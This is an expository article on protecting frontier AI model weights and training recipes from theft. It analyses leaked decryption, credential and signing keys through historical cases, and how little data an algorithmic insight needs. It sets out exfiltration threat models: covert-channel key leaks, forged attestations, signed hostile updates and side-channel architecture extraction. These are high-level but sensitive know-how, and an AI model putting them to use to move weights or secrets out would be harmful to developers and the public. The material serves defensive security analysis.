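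The phrase usually comes up in discussions of quantum computers, which could break the public-key methods in common use today. AES-256 would probably survive, because the best known quantum attack still needs about 2^128 steps. But some systems use a public-key method to protect the data key when sending it between sites. An attacker who recorded both that transfer and the ciphertext could eventually decrypt the file without any leak from the cluster. No existing quantum computer is close to doing this.

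How much the delay reduces the value of the theft depends on the attacker's purpose. When Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights soon lose their value as newer models appear, Nevo agreed that this matters for economic competition between countries, although a theft could still be worth years of progress. He was more worried about misuse, because a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

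Owners often respond to a suspected leak by changing the key, which security engineers call key rotation. For a password this works well, because the system stops accepting the old one. A decryption key doesn't need any system's permission. The attacker runs the decryption on a private machine, and the mathematics works the same whether or not the owner has retired the key. What rotation achieves depends on which key the owner replaces:

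| Owner's action after the ciphertext has been copied | Effect on the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Replace the wrapping key | The same data key still opens it |
| Encrypt the weights again with a new data key and archive the old one | The old data key still opens it if it leaks from the archive |
| Encrypt the weights again with a new data key and destroy every copy of the old one | Nobody can open it, unless the old key leaked earlier |

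Replacing the wrapping key takes little computation, because only the 32-byte data key has to be encrypted again, not a terabyte of weights. If the old wrapping key leaks, the replacement helps only if the attacker doesn't already have a copy of the data key wrapped with the old key. An attacker who copied the whole file before the change can still use the old wrapping key to recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

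The owner can make the stolen copy of the weights useless only by destroying the old data key before it leaks. This is hard because the key may survive in a backup of the key service or on a customer's machine. It can also be recovered from the old wrapped data key for as long as the old wrapping key exists, and key services commonly keep earlier wrapping keys after a rotation so that users can still open old files.

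### Three keys that leaked

Each part of this reasoning has a precedent outside AI. In 2010 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, gave the Guardian journalist David Leigh access to an encrypted file of about 251,000 US diplomatic cables. Assange wrote down the passphrase except for one word, which Leigh had to remember. The encrypted file stayed on a WikiLeaks server. Around the end of the year, WikiLeaks supporters copied the server's contents and spread them online without realising the file was included.

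In February 2011 Leigh and Luke Harding published a book about WikiLeaks that included the complete passphrase. The Guardian later said it had understood the passphrase to be temporary, but WikiLeaks denied having said so. Unlike a server login, a passphrase can't be made to expire once other people have downloaded the file it opens. The file and passphrase were both public for about six months before the German weekly *Der Freitag* reported in August that they were available online. Within days readers had matched the passphrase to the file, and on 2 September WikiLeaks published all the cables without removing the names of informants.

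The passphrase had 58 characters, or 464 bits of plain text, and was strong enough that nobody is known to have guessed it. The encryption worked until the passphrase appeared in print. An AI developer is unlikely to print a data key in a book, but people could easily repeat the misunderstanding about the "temporary" passphrase. For example, a customer's administrator who believes that a rotated key is harmless may leave it in a log file or an email.

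The closest parallel to a leak from a hierarchy of keys is the 2007 leak from AACS, the system film studios used to encrypt films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. Each player contained secret device keys, from which it calculated a series of further keys, ending with the one that decrypted the film. Anyone could buy the encrypted films, so their protection depended on keeping the keys secret. At the end of 2006, a programmer showed how to decrypt individual films with keys taken from the memory of a software player. In February 2007, another programmer found a 128-bit "processing key", higher up in the series, that worked for essentially every disc released up to then. The keys to individual films resemble data keys, and the processing key resembles a wrapping key.

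The organisation behind AACS sent legal demands to websites that printed the key, which led thousands of people to repost it. It also withdrew the compromised keys, so discs made from then on needed different ones. The new discs reached shops in May 2007, and their processing key was on the internet within days. Even if the new key had stayed secret, it would have protected only new discs, because the ones already in people's homes still opened with the old key.

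Protecting keys was much harder for AACS than it is for an AI developer, because the keys had to be in players that millions of people owned and could take apart. A closed model runs on far fewer, better-protected machines. But a developer who puts a model on customers' premises still gives them both an encrypted file and a machine that can decrypt it, which is the same basic problem AACS had.

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He photographed lists of the daily keys for the Navy's cipher machines, and after he left the Navy he relied on a friend who was still serving. The FBI arrested him in 1985. The Soviet defector Vitaly Yurchenko said the keys had let the KGB read more than a million messages.

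Anyone with a suitable receiver could record the ciphertext, because the Navy broadcast its messages by radio. Walker usually delivered his film several months apart, so many of the keys had expired by the time they arrived, but they could still decrypt recorded messages from the days when the Navy had used them.

The Navy limited the damage by changing its keys daily. Each key opened only one day's messages, so the Soviet Union needed a steady supply of keys from someone inside. Changing keys doesn't protect model weights in the same way, because each new ciphertext contains the same weights. If an owner re-encrypts a finished model with a new key every month for a year, an attacker can get the whole model from any one of the twelve encrypted versions and its matching key. Changing keys often helps only if the owner also destroys the old keys or the attacker never obtained the old files.

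In the three leaks, people carried the keys out, published them, or extracted them from equipment they owned. None of the leaks involved a covert channel, so the cases provide little evidence about how often attackers will get keys out of isolated clusters by radio or magnetic signals. They do support the claim that a small key can decrypt a large amount of ciphertext, even ciphertext that someone copied long before.

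### Why not steal the decrypted weights?

A cluster has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a malicious program on the right machine may be able to read them directly. But sending them out would take centuries over a covert channel that can send the key in under a second. The program sends the key instead because the attacker can get the encrypted weights elsewhere.

A malicious program that can read the weights can't necessarily read the data key that decrypts them. In some systems, the storage drive or a separate server does the decryption and gives the program a terabyte of plain weights without the key. Comparing those weights with the ciphertext doesn't reveal the key, because AES is designed to keep it secret even from someone who has large amounts of both.

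In the design that NVIDIA describes for customers' machines, the key is easier to reach because the program that runs the model receives it unencrypted. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against vulnerabilities in that program. An attacker who takes over the program while it loads the weights might therefore get the key as well. If the software erases the key right after loading, an attacker who arrives later finds only the decrypted weights, at least until the next restart.

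An attacker with access to the machine that encrypts the weights may not have to send anything out. If malicious code there replaces the random data key with one the attacker already knows, the attacker can read every copy encrypted with that key as soon as the copy leaves the cluster. Such a fault can go unnoticed for years. From 2006 to 2008, a mistake in Debian Linux's encryption library left it with almost no real randomness, so it could produce only about 32,000 different keys for a given type of computer and key size. An attacker could try them all in a short time, but most users noticed nothing because the keys looked random and worked normally.

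This last attack requires control of the encryption step, which a well-run site would give to an HSM or to a small, closely checked program. A bandwidth limit can't stop the attack because, before the cluster sends any data, the attacker already has the only secret they need.

### No ciphertext within reach

A leaked key does not give away the weights if the attacker can never get a file that it opens. Suppose a developer trains a model in an isolated cluster and keeps every copy there, including the backups. If a malicious program leaks the 32-byte data key, the attacker still has to get the encrypted weights out of the cluster, which takes as long as it did before the leak.

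The threat also disappears if the encrypted copies elsewhere use different keys. The leaked key might protect the cluster's own disks, while a separate key protects the copies that go to customers. The attacker would then need that second key, which may never have been in the memory of the machine running the malicious program. A shared wrapping key would weaken this separation, because anyone who obtained it could decrypt both keys.

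An owner can meet this condition for a research model that never leaves the building. It is much harder to meet for a commercial model, which has to be sent to inference sites and perhaps to customers. An owner who relies on confidential computing at those sites has already accepted that other people will hold the ciphertext.

The condition also has to hold for as long as the files exist. A failed drive may go back to its manufacturer, and old drives leave the building when the owner replaces them. If the data on such a drive is still encrypted with a key that leaked three years earlier, the attacker can read it once they get the drive.

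## What does a leaked credential or signing key allow?

A leaked credential or signing key lets a thief impersonate someone or something, such as a staff member, an approved machine or a software supplier. Unlike a decryption key, it works only if some system accepts it, so the thief has to reach that system before the owner cancels the secret.

How much an air gap helps depends on where the check takes place:

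| Leaked secret | What the thief can do | Does it work from outside an air gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access token | Log in as one user or program | Only on connected systems that accept it |
| Token-signing key | Create logins for any user | Only on connected systems that trust the key |
| Attestation-signing key | Make an unapproved machine look approved | Yes, if a key service outside the cluster trusts it |
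| Code-signing key | Make hostile software look genuine | Yes, if staff carry the software in |

### Login credentials and tokens

A thief outside an isolated cluster cannot log in with its administrator password. The password becomes useful if the thief recruits someone who works inside, or if the password also opens a connected system. An administrator may carelessly use the same password for the cluster and the office network, or carelessly copy in a script that still contains the access key to the company's cloud storage, which may hold encrypted weights.

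The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025 show how stolen login tokens can expose data in connected services. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers link it to other services, such as the Salesforce databases that hold their customer records. Each link uses an OAuth token, a string that lets one service use an account at another without the password. Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

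The intruders then searched the exported records for more secrets, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). So intruders could steal the key to a company's cloud storage because an employee had once pasted it into a support request.

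An older case involved SecurID tokens, small devices made by the security company RSA that display a new login code every 30 or 60 seconds. Each token calculates its codes from the time and a secret number called a seed, and a server checks them using its own copy of the seed. The seed has 128 bits, according to Boston University's *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, so it is half the size of an AES-256 key. Anyone who knows the seed can produce valid codes without the token, although most thieves would still need the user's name and a PIN or password.

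RSA had about 40 million tokens in use in 2011, its spokeswoman said in Treasury & Risk's *RSA to Replace Security Tokens After Data Breach* (2011). Leaking the seeds for all of them, 640 MB in total, would take two months at 1,000 bit/s. A thief targeting one company would need far fewer seeds. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin replaced 45,000 tokens after the theft, and leaking their seeds would take 96 minutes at the same rate.

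Two former RSA executives describe the theft in Malicious Life's two-part podcast *RSA Breach*. In March 2011 attackers got in through an infected spreadsheet that seemed to come from a recruitment partner. An employee noticed an odd stream of data leaving the company's servers and shut down production, which stopped the transfer partway. The file that had already left contained encrypted secret SecurID material. The executives don't describe how RSA isolated the server that held the seeds, but even if it had an air gap, this copy wasn't protected, because the file left over the company's network.

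Accounts differ on whether the attackers could read the file. IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes an open letter from that June in which RSA's chairman confirmed that attackers had used information from the theft in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin. Sam Curry, then RSA's chief technology officer, told Malicious Life that the company reached a different conclusion in October but did not make it public. It had found evidence that the attackers returned in April to look for the decryption key, so they probably never had it.

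The letter is probably the better evidence, because RSA wrote it soon after the events and it damaged the company's reputation. Curry was defending his former employer ten years later, without publishing the evidence. Both accounts could be true if the attackers used some other stolen information against Lockheed.

### Keys that sign tokens and attestations

In a large organisation, a central identity system usually checks a user's password once and issues a signed token containing the user's identity and an expiry time. Other services verify the signature with a public key. Anyone with the private signing key can create a valid token for any user without knowing that user's password.

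In 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, did this with a Microsoft key. It read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a US government panel, three failures at Microsoft made the intrusion possible:

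- Someone obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.
- The key still worked. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys altogether, because the manual process had contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an active key was getting old.
- Software that checked tokens for business email didn't distinguish consumer keys from business keys, so a consumer key opened government mailboxes.

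Microsoft doesn't know how or when the key was lost. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key and that the attacker had a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a failed program's memory), which staff moved from the isolated signing network to the internet-connected corporate network after the signing system crashed in April 2021. Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account that could read the dump. Microsoft later admitted that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It still considers an operational error of this kind the leading hypothesis, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence for it.

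The case is therefore not a proven leak from an isolated network, but the hypothesis shows how a key could leak without a covert channel. Engineers routinely take crash dumps and log files out of isolated systems to find faults, and a 32-byte key is easy to overlook in a file of several gigabytes.

A forged token, like a stolen password, works only if the thief can present it over a network. A signing key used only by an isolated cluster's own identity system is of no use outside the cluster. But if the company's offices use the same key, one leak from the cluster can give the thief access to the company's email, source code and cloud storage.

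Keys that sign attestations are more dangerous to an owner who sends encrypted models to other sites. Researchers have extracted some of these keys from server hardware. A thief who has one can forge the attestation that a key broker requires before it releases the data key, and a thief who also has the ciphertext can then read the weights. The thief never has to enter the isolated cluster, provided the broker is reachable and has no other way to identify the machine.

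### Keys that sign code

A software developer signs a program with a private key, and the receiving computer checks the signature with the matching public key before installing it. This check doesn't need a network connection, so a stolen code-signing key works as well against an air-gapped computer as against a connected one, as long as somebody brings the software in.

That turns an outward leak into an inward attack:

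1. The attacker obtains the key that signs software for the cluster.
2. The attacker writes a hostile update and signs it.
3. The attacker slips the update into the supply of files waiting for import, for example by breaking into the connected server where staff collect them.
4. Staff carry the update across the air gap. The cluster's machines find a valid signature and install it.

The attacker must still deliver the signed update (step 3), and a site that tests updates before installing them may catch the hostile code. An attacker who leaked the key over a covert channel already had a program inside, but the update can give that attacker much more access. The first program may run on one machine with an ordinary user's permissions, whereas an update may reach every machine and run with full control. The update also offers a way back in after the owner finds and removes the first program.

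Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, came to light in 2010. The attackers signed parts of it with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so that Windows would load those parts without a warning. It could spread by USB stick, so it didn't need an internet connection, which the plant's control systems lacked. The keys almost certainly came from the companies rather than from Natanz, which suggests that the owner of an isolated site also has to worry about keys its suppliers hold.

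OpenAI's code-signing keys were exposed twice in the spring of 2026. On 31 March an automated process that the company used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The process had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malicious code probably didn't take the certificate, partly because of when it ran, but the company replaced it anyway. Part of the cause was a setting that fetched whatever version carried a certain label, instead of one fixed version.

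In the second, more serious incident, malicious code in another library, TanStack, infected two employees' computers and took credentials from source-code repositories that the employees could open. Those repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists the signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android among those affected. OpenAI had begun to introduce protections after the first incident, but the two computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with its keys in either incident.

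These keys were used to sign applications for the public, and nothing suggests that they could have been used to install software in a training cluster. The incidents show that a well-resourced developer kept signing keys where an infected programming library could reach them. Both the keys and the libraries were on connected systems, so an attacker would not have needed a covert channel.

### Expiry and the speed of a leak

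A credential with an expiry date stops working even if nobody notices the theft. This makes it the one kind of small secret that a tight bandwidth limit can protect, because the secret has to get out before it expires. The slowest perfect channel that can manage this carries:

| Secret | Size | Valid for | Slowest useful channel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random access token | 256 bits | 1 hour | 0.07 bit/s |
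| Signed access token | 8,000 bits | 1 hour | 2.2 bit/s |
| Root signing key | 256 bits | 10 years | 1 bit every 14 days |

A root signing key starts a chain of trust by signing other keys, which sign software or tokens. Devices trust the root key because its public half is built into them. Replacing it means updating every such device, so owners make root keys valid for a long time. A key valid for ten years lasts about 88,000 times as long as the one-hour token, so almost any channel is fast enough to leak it before it expires.

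Short-lived tokens protect less than the table suggests if the same machine holds the secret that produces them, because a thief who takes that secret can get new tokens for as long as it remains valid. A SecurID code expires within a minute, but a thief with the seed can generate new codes until someone replaces the device. The Hacker News reports that the Drift intruders took refresh tokens as well as access tokens. A refresh token lasts longer than an access token, and a program exchanges it for a new access token when the old one expires.

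### Revocation depends on noticing

An owner can also cancel a credential before it expires, which is called revocation. The thief can then use the secret until it expires or until the owner has noticed the loss and completed the revocation, whichever comes first:

| What the owner does | One-hour token | Ten-year root key |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notices nothing | Up to 1 hour | Up to 10 years |
| Notices after 30 days and needs 30 more to revoke | Up to 1 hour | 60 days |
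| Notices after a day and revokes at once | Up to 1 hour | 1 day |

Owners have often been slow to notice a leak. The State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access. It used its own alert, based on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft revoked the key on 24 June, and the attackers switched almost immediately to phishing, which suggests that the revocation worked. The Board found that the key wouldn't have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or had set up alerts for old ones.

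Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August 2025, two days after the last known theft of Salesforce data. The intruders had stolen the tokens by the end of June and first used them in August, so tokens set to expire after 30 days without renewal would have stopped working before the campaign began. After the revocation, the intruders still had the exported data and any passwords in it, so Larsen and colleagues told the affected companies to search their own records for exposed secrets and cancel those too.

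The owner of a leaked credential may notice its misuse, because a system has to accept the credential and can record the event. But decrypting a stolen file leaves the owner no such record.

An owner who notices a leak may still hesitate to revoke the credential because doing so disrupts legitimate users. OpenAI allowed about 30 days before revocation in each of its two cases, because revoking the certificate immediately could have stopped customers from opening genuine applications. In the meantime, Apple refused to notarize new software signed with the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's approval of a Mac program, and by default Macs block downloaded programs that lack it. A cluster that checks only the developer's signature has no such second safeguard.

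Replacing secrets built into hardware is slower and more expensive. RSA began offering replacement tokens widely in June 2011, almost three months after it disclosed the theft. Lockheed's 45,000 new tokens were in the post that month, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. The breach cost RSA's parent company, EMC, a total of $66 million, according to CRN's *RSA SecureID Breach Costs EMC $66 Million*.

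An air gap also delays the revocation of a stolen key. Connected computers can learn over the network that a key is no longer valid, but somebody has to bring that notice into an isolated cluster. If staff import updates once a month, the machines inside may keep accepting code signed with a stolen key for weeks after everyone else has stopped trusting it. The next delivery could contain both the revocation notice and a hostile update signed with the old key, and the machines might accept the update if they install it before the notice.

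## How much of a training method fits in a short message?

Some of the most valuable ideas in AI training fit in a sentence, and the main settings of a large model fit in a few hundred characters. A message that short leaves out the data, working code and experience needed to use it, so its value depends heavily on who receives it.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., RAND, July 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, apply to a model's main training. Others improve a model after that stage, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. A third group makes a finished model run faster or answer better without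 retraining. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name six properties that affect how easily an insight leaks or how much a thief would want it:

- Size. One person can memorize a short trick, but a large engineering system is much harder to carry away.
- Access. Each additional employee who needs the insight is another possible source of a leak.
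- Medium. An insight may exist as code, as a document, on a slide or only in somebody's head, and a thief needs a different method for each.
- Observability. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from a model's answers or speed, while a subtle change to training may leave no visible trace.
- Transferability. A technique that works for many models and types of hardware is worth more to a thief than one that suits a single system.
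- Shelf life. An insight stops giving an advantage when a better technique replaces it or when competitors find it themselves, which can take weeks or years.

The same insight often exists in several places. A training recipe may be in the code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, so a thief can get it by copying the code, stealing a document or talking to a developer.

An insight's value is only weakly related to how easy it is to defend, and attention is the clearest example. Attention is the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It lets the model weigh every earlier word when it processes the next one. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an insight of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's finding of a weak relationship is a judgment from examples, because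 nobody has measured the correlation. But this one example shows that an owner can't count on the most valuable ideas being large.

### From a sentence to a code base

The length of a description depends on how much the recipient already knows. The sizes in this table are rough estimates. Every recipient also needs data and computers.

| Description | Assumed size | After compression | What the recipient must still supply |
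|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sentence | 150 characters | 100 bytes | The design, the settings and the code |
| Pseudocode | 20 lines, 800 characters | 400 bytes | Working code that runs fast on real hardware |
| Configuration file | 2 KB | 800 bytes | The program that reads the file |
| Code base | 50,000 lines, 2 MB | 400 KB | The reasons for the choices in it |

Pseudocode describes the steps of a program without the details a computer needs to run it. A configuration file lists settings, such as the number of layers. Compression replaces repeated passages with shorter references, so it saves a lot on a large code base and little on a single sentence. At 1 bit/s, even the compressed code base would leak in 37 days.

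Published models show how short a useful list of settings can be. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024 and described its training in an unusually detailed technical report. Its main settings fit in two lines:

    layers=126 width=16384 ffn=53248 heads=128 kv=8 vocab=128256 rope=5e5 act=swiglu norm=rms
    opt=adamw lr=8e-5 warmup=8000 steps=1200000 end=8e-7 tokens=15.6T batch=4M,8M,16M mix=general50,reasoning25,code17,multilingual8

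The upper line gives the architecture in 89 characters. That is enough to calculate the model's size, about 406 billion parameters, which agrees with its name. The lower line covers the main stage of training, including the amount of text (15.6 trillion tokens) and the percentage that came from each type of source. Together the lines take 218 characters, or 1,744 bits, which is less than one of the two primes in an RSA-4096 key. A compression program would save little on text this short. If the sender and receiver agreed on the order of the items beforehand, they could drop the labels and use only about 100 characters.

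The message is this short partly because its terms are public. "Swiglu", for instance, refers to a formula anyone can look up. If Meta had invented the formula and kept it secret, the sender would have to explain it, probably in a few lines of pseudocode. A 10 KB recipe has room for the two lines above, ten techniques in pseudocode and about a page of notes.

Even a 10 KB recipe would leave out most of what Meta needed to build the model. The training text is roughly 60 TB, many times the size of the weights, and "code17" gives the share of program code in it without identifying the programs or how Meta filtered them. Meta trained on up to 16,000 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day period, or about one every three hours, so it needed software to detect each failure and restart the work. The two lines also omit the later training that turned the model into a useful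 assistant. They give only the settings that worked, so a recipient with different hardware or data wouldn't know which numbers are safe to change. Meta learned that from failed experiments.

### How much of the gain comes from a few ideas?

A short message can matter a great deal if progress has come mainly from a few compact ideas, and some evidence suggests it has. An earlier study estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify these methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

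They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches the old one's result with a tenth of the computation, its gain is 10. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and recorded how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components had a gain of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total of 21.7 over the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured total was 7.9.

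The next experiment compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy accuracy target to 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to a typical large training run of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
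| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the progress, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Engineers often state the rule for balancing size and data, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, as something like "Train on about 20 tokens for every parameter". That is 44 characters, and by this estimate the rule cut the computation needed for a large model by almost three quarters. The estimate assumes that developers had been following an older, worse rule, but for many models outsiders don't know whether they had.

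The large numbers depend on extrapolating from much smaller models. The biggest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, about 35,000 times fewer than a trillion-parameter model. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the key exponent in their calculation by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still made up most of the gain. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and part of the difference could come from better training data, which they didn't test. They also didn't test methods introduced after 2023, including recent work on reinforcement learning.

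The study is good evidence that a compact idea can be worth a lot, but researchers published both of these ideas openly, so it provides little evidence about the secrets that companies hold today. The best-known claim about those comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example, and he was asking for more government help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress the danger. The figure is still plausible, because a few lines that save 10% of the computation on a $1 billion training run are worth $100 million.

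### The recipient needs computers

A stolen technique saves computation only for somebody who has computers to train on. Gundlach and colleagues found that the past decade's efficiency gains are smaller at small scale. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be a factor of 20 instead of several thousand. A small group that had somehow stolen the transformer in 2012 would have gained far less from it than a large company.

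Evidence from recent models also suggests that computing power is important. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical model to split the differences in test scores into the effects of training computation, release date and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model. Among the best models, computation explained 80–90% of performance. The computation used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread across the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

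Below the top, the developer mattered more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used computation about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. These figures are an upper limit on the efficiency gain a short message could transfer, because some of a developer's advantage may come from a better dataset or from an existing model that helps train the new one, and neither fits in a few kilobytes.

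The two studies are compatible. The transformer was a huge advance over the LSTM, but by 2022 every serious developer had it, so it couldn't explain why one developer's models were better than another's. Secrets can also be valuable even though computation matters more. A technique that halves the computation needed would hardly show in data where models differ by factors of thousands, yet it would save its owner half the cost of every training run. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that more chips still produce a better model, however much efficiency improves. A thief with the leading developer's training method but only a tenth of its chips would therefore still be behind.

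### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Engineers know many things they have never written down, such as which warnings to ignore or what a failing training run looks like in its first hour. A recipient without this tacit knowledge may be unable to use a correct description of a training method.

An experiment with AI agents gives some idea of how much a short description of a training method can leave out. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 and published the training script for every record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) used these records to set 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the script for one record and had to write the faster script for the next.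 It could also receive a description of the changes between them, as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper.

The score was the fraction of the improvement the agent recovered:

score = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it scored 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found that the agents struggled even with detailed descriptions. These conditions were generous compared with a theft, since the agents had working code, the right hardware and a description that a person had checked.

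The agents used models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are much worse at programming than the models of late 2026. A thief today could get better help, and experienced human engineers would probably have done better than these agents even at the time. The missing know-how therefore still makes a stolen description harder to use, but it matters less as models improve.

### Competitors may find it anyway

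A stolen technique gives the recipient a lead only until the same idea becomes available some other way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a stolen technique that doubles efficiency is worth eight months of ordinary progress, and one that improves it eightfold is worth two years. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold fall in cost each year, a doubling would be worth only six months.

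Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, stayed exclusive for less time than that. OpenAI released its first one, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. A competitor who stole OpenAI's method on the day of the release would have been about four months ahead of one who waited for DeepSeek's paper. RAND mentions reasoning models as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. Training tricks that can't be detected from a model's behaviour may stay exclusive for longer, but their owners have no reason to say so, so it is hard to estimate how long a secret typically lasts.

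### Stolen weights and stolen recipes

These limits apply much less to stolen weights, which the thief can use almost immediately:

| | Stolen weights | Stolen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the running example | 1 TB | 10 KB |
| Ready for use | Once loaded on suitable servers | After months of engineering and training |
| What the thief needs | Servers to run the model | A training cluster, data and skilled staff |
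| What the thief gets | One model, which can be adapted | Better results from several generations of models |
| What reduces the value | Newer models | Publication, rediscovery or a better technique |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with RLHF. An adversary who had stolen that technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Suppose a company plans three training runs costing $100 million, $300 million and $1 billion. A stolen technique that halves the computation saves the company $700 million if nobody publishes it in the meantime. A group that can't afford any training run saves nothing, though it could sell the technique to somebody who can.

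A complete recipe would also let a thief skip many of the experiments that led to it, though the thief would still have to pay for the final training run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computation for that run for its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. RAND cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. For a leading model, skipping experiments may be the larger saving, although a thief who wants to improve on the recipe will need to run some as well.

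An actor who wants to misuse a model soon would prefer the weights, while a state or company with its own training cluster might get more from the recipe. Someone who steals the weights may also learn part of the recipe from them, but training with the recipe produces only a similar model.

### Reading an architecture from emissions

An attacker may be able to learn part of the training method without running a program inside the cluster. A chip running a neural network performs a different pattern of operations for each type and size of layer, which changes its power use and radio emissions. An observer can measure these changes and infer the layers' types and sizes, much as in a side-channel attack on an encryption key.

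In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey, Yaman and Aysu recovered the settings of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial chip used in devices such as cameras. They held a probe close to the chip and worked out the network one layer at a time, comparing the recorded signal with signals from layers whose settings they knew. They reported more than 99% accuracy in identifying the settings, which included each layer's type and dimensions but not its weights. In response to this attack, *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add side-channel protection to existing chips of this kind.

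Other researchers have had similar results with graphics processors. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines radio emissions with timing to tell image-recognition networks apart. In 2021 Maia and colleagues recovered the structure of networks from the magnetic field around a graphics card's power cable, with a sensor that cost about $3.

In the Llama example, such an attack could recover much of the upper line, which describes the architecture, but little of the lower line, which describes training, because measuring a finished model doesn't reveal the text it learned from. The experiments also took their measurements at close range, from chips running a single, fairly small network. A large language model is spread over many accelerators that run at the same time, and nobody has publicly shown that an observer outside a data centre can separate their signals. For now, the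 method is a greater threat to models on devices that an attacker can buy and take home.

### Recipes leave with people

RAND's experts were more worried about people. Its report draws on 20 specialists in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the rest contributed separately. They rated how feasible each attack method would be for attackers of different strength. The project team combined these ratings with interviews and a literature search, and ended up with 44 methods.

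Most of the methods can also be used to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six specifically for insights. These include looking over someone's shoulder, recruiting information from former employees, and elicitation, which means steering an ordinary conversation to get someone to reveal a secret. None of these would get a terabyte of weights out of a building.

The participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the collection of secrets through people. This includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and having a spy apply for a job, but an employee can also leak an insight by accident in a conference talk. The participants considered former employees a feasible source even for OC1 attackers, the weakest on RAND's scale. The ranking is based on the opinions of 20 experts, a small sample, and not on a count of incidents. It fits the fact that people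 have to know insights, unlike weights, to do their work.

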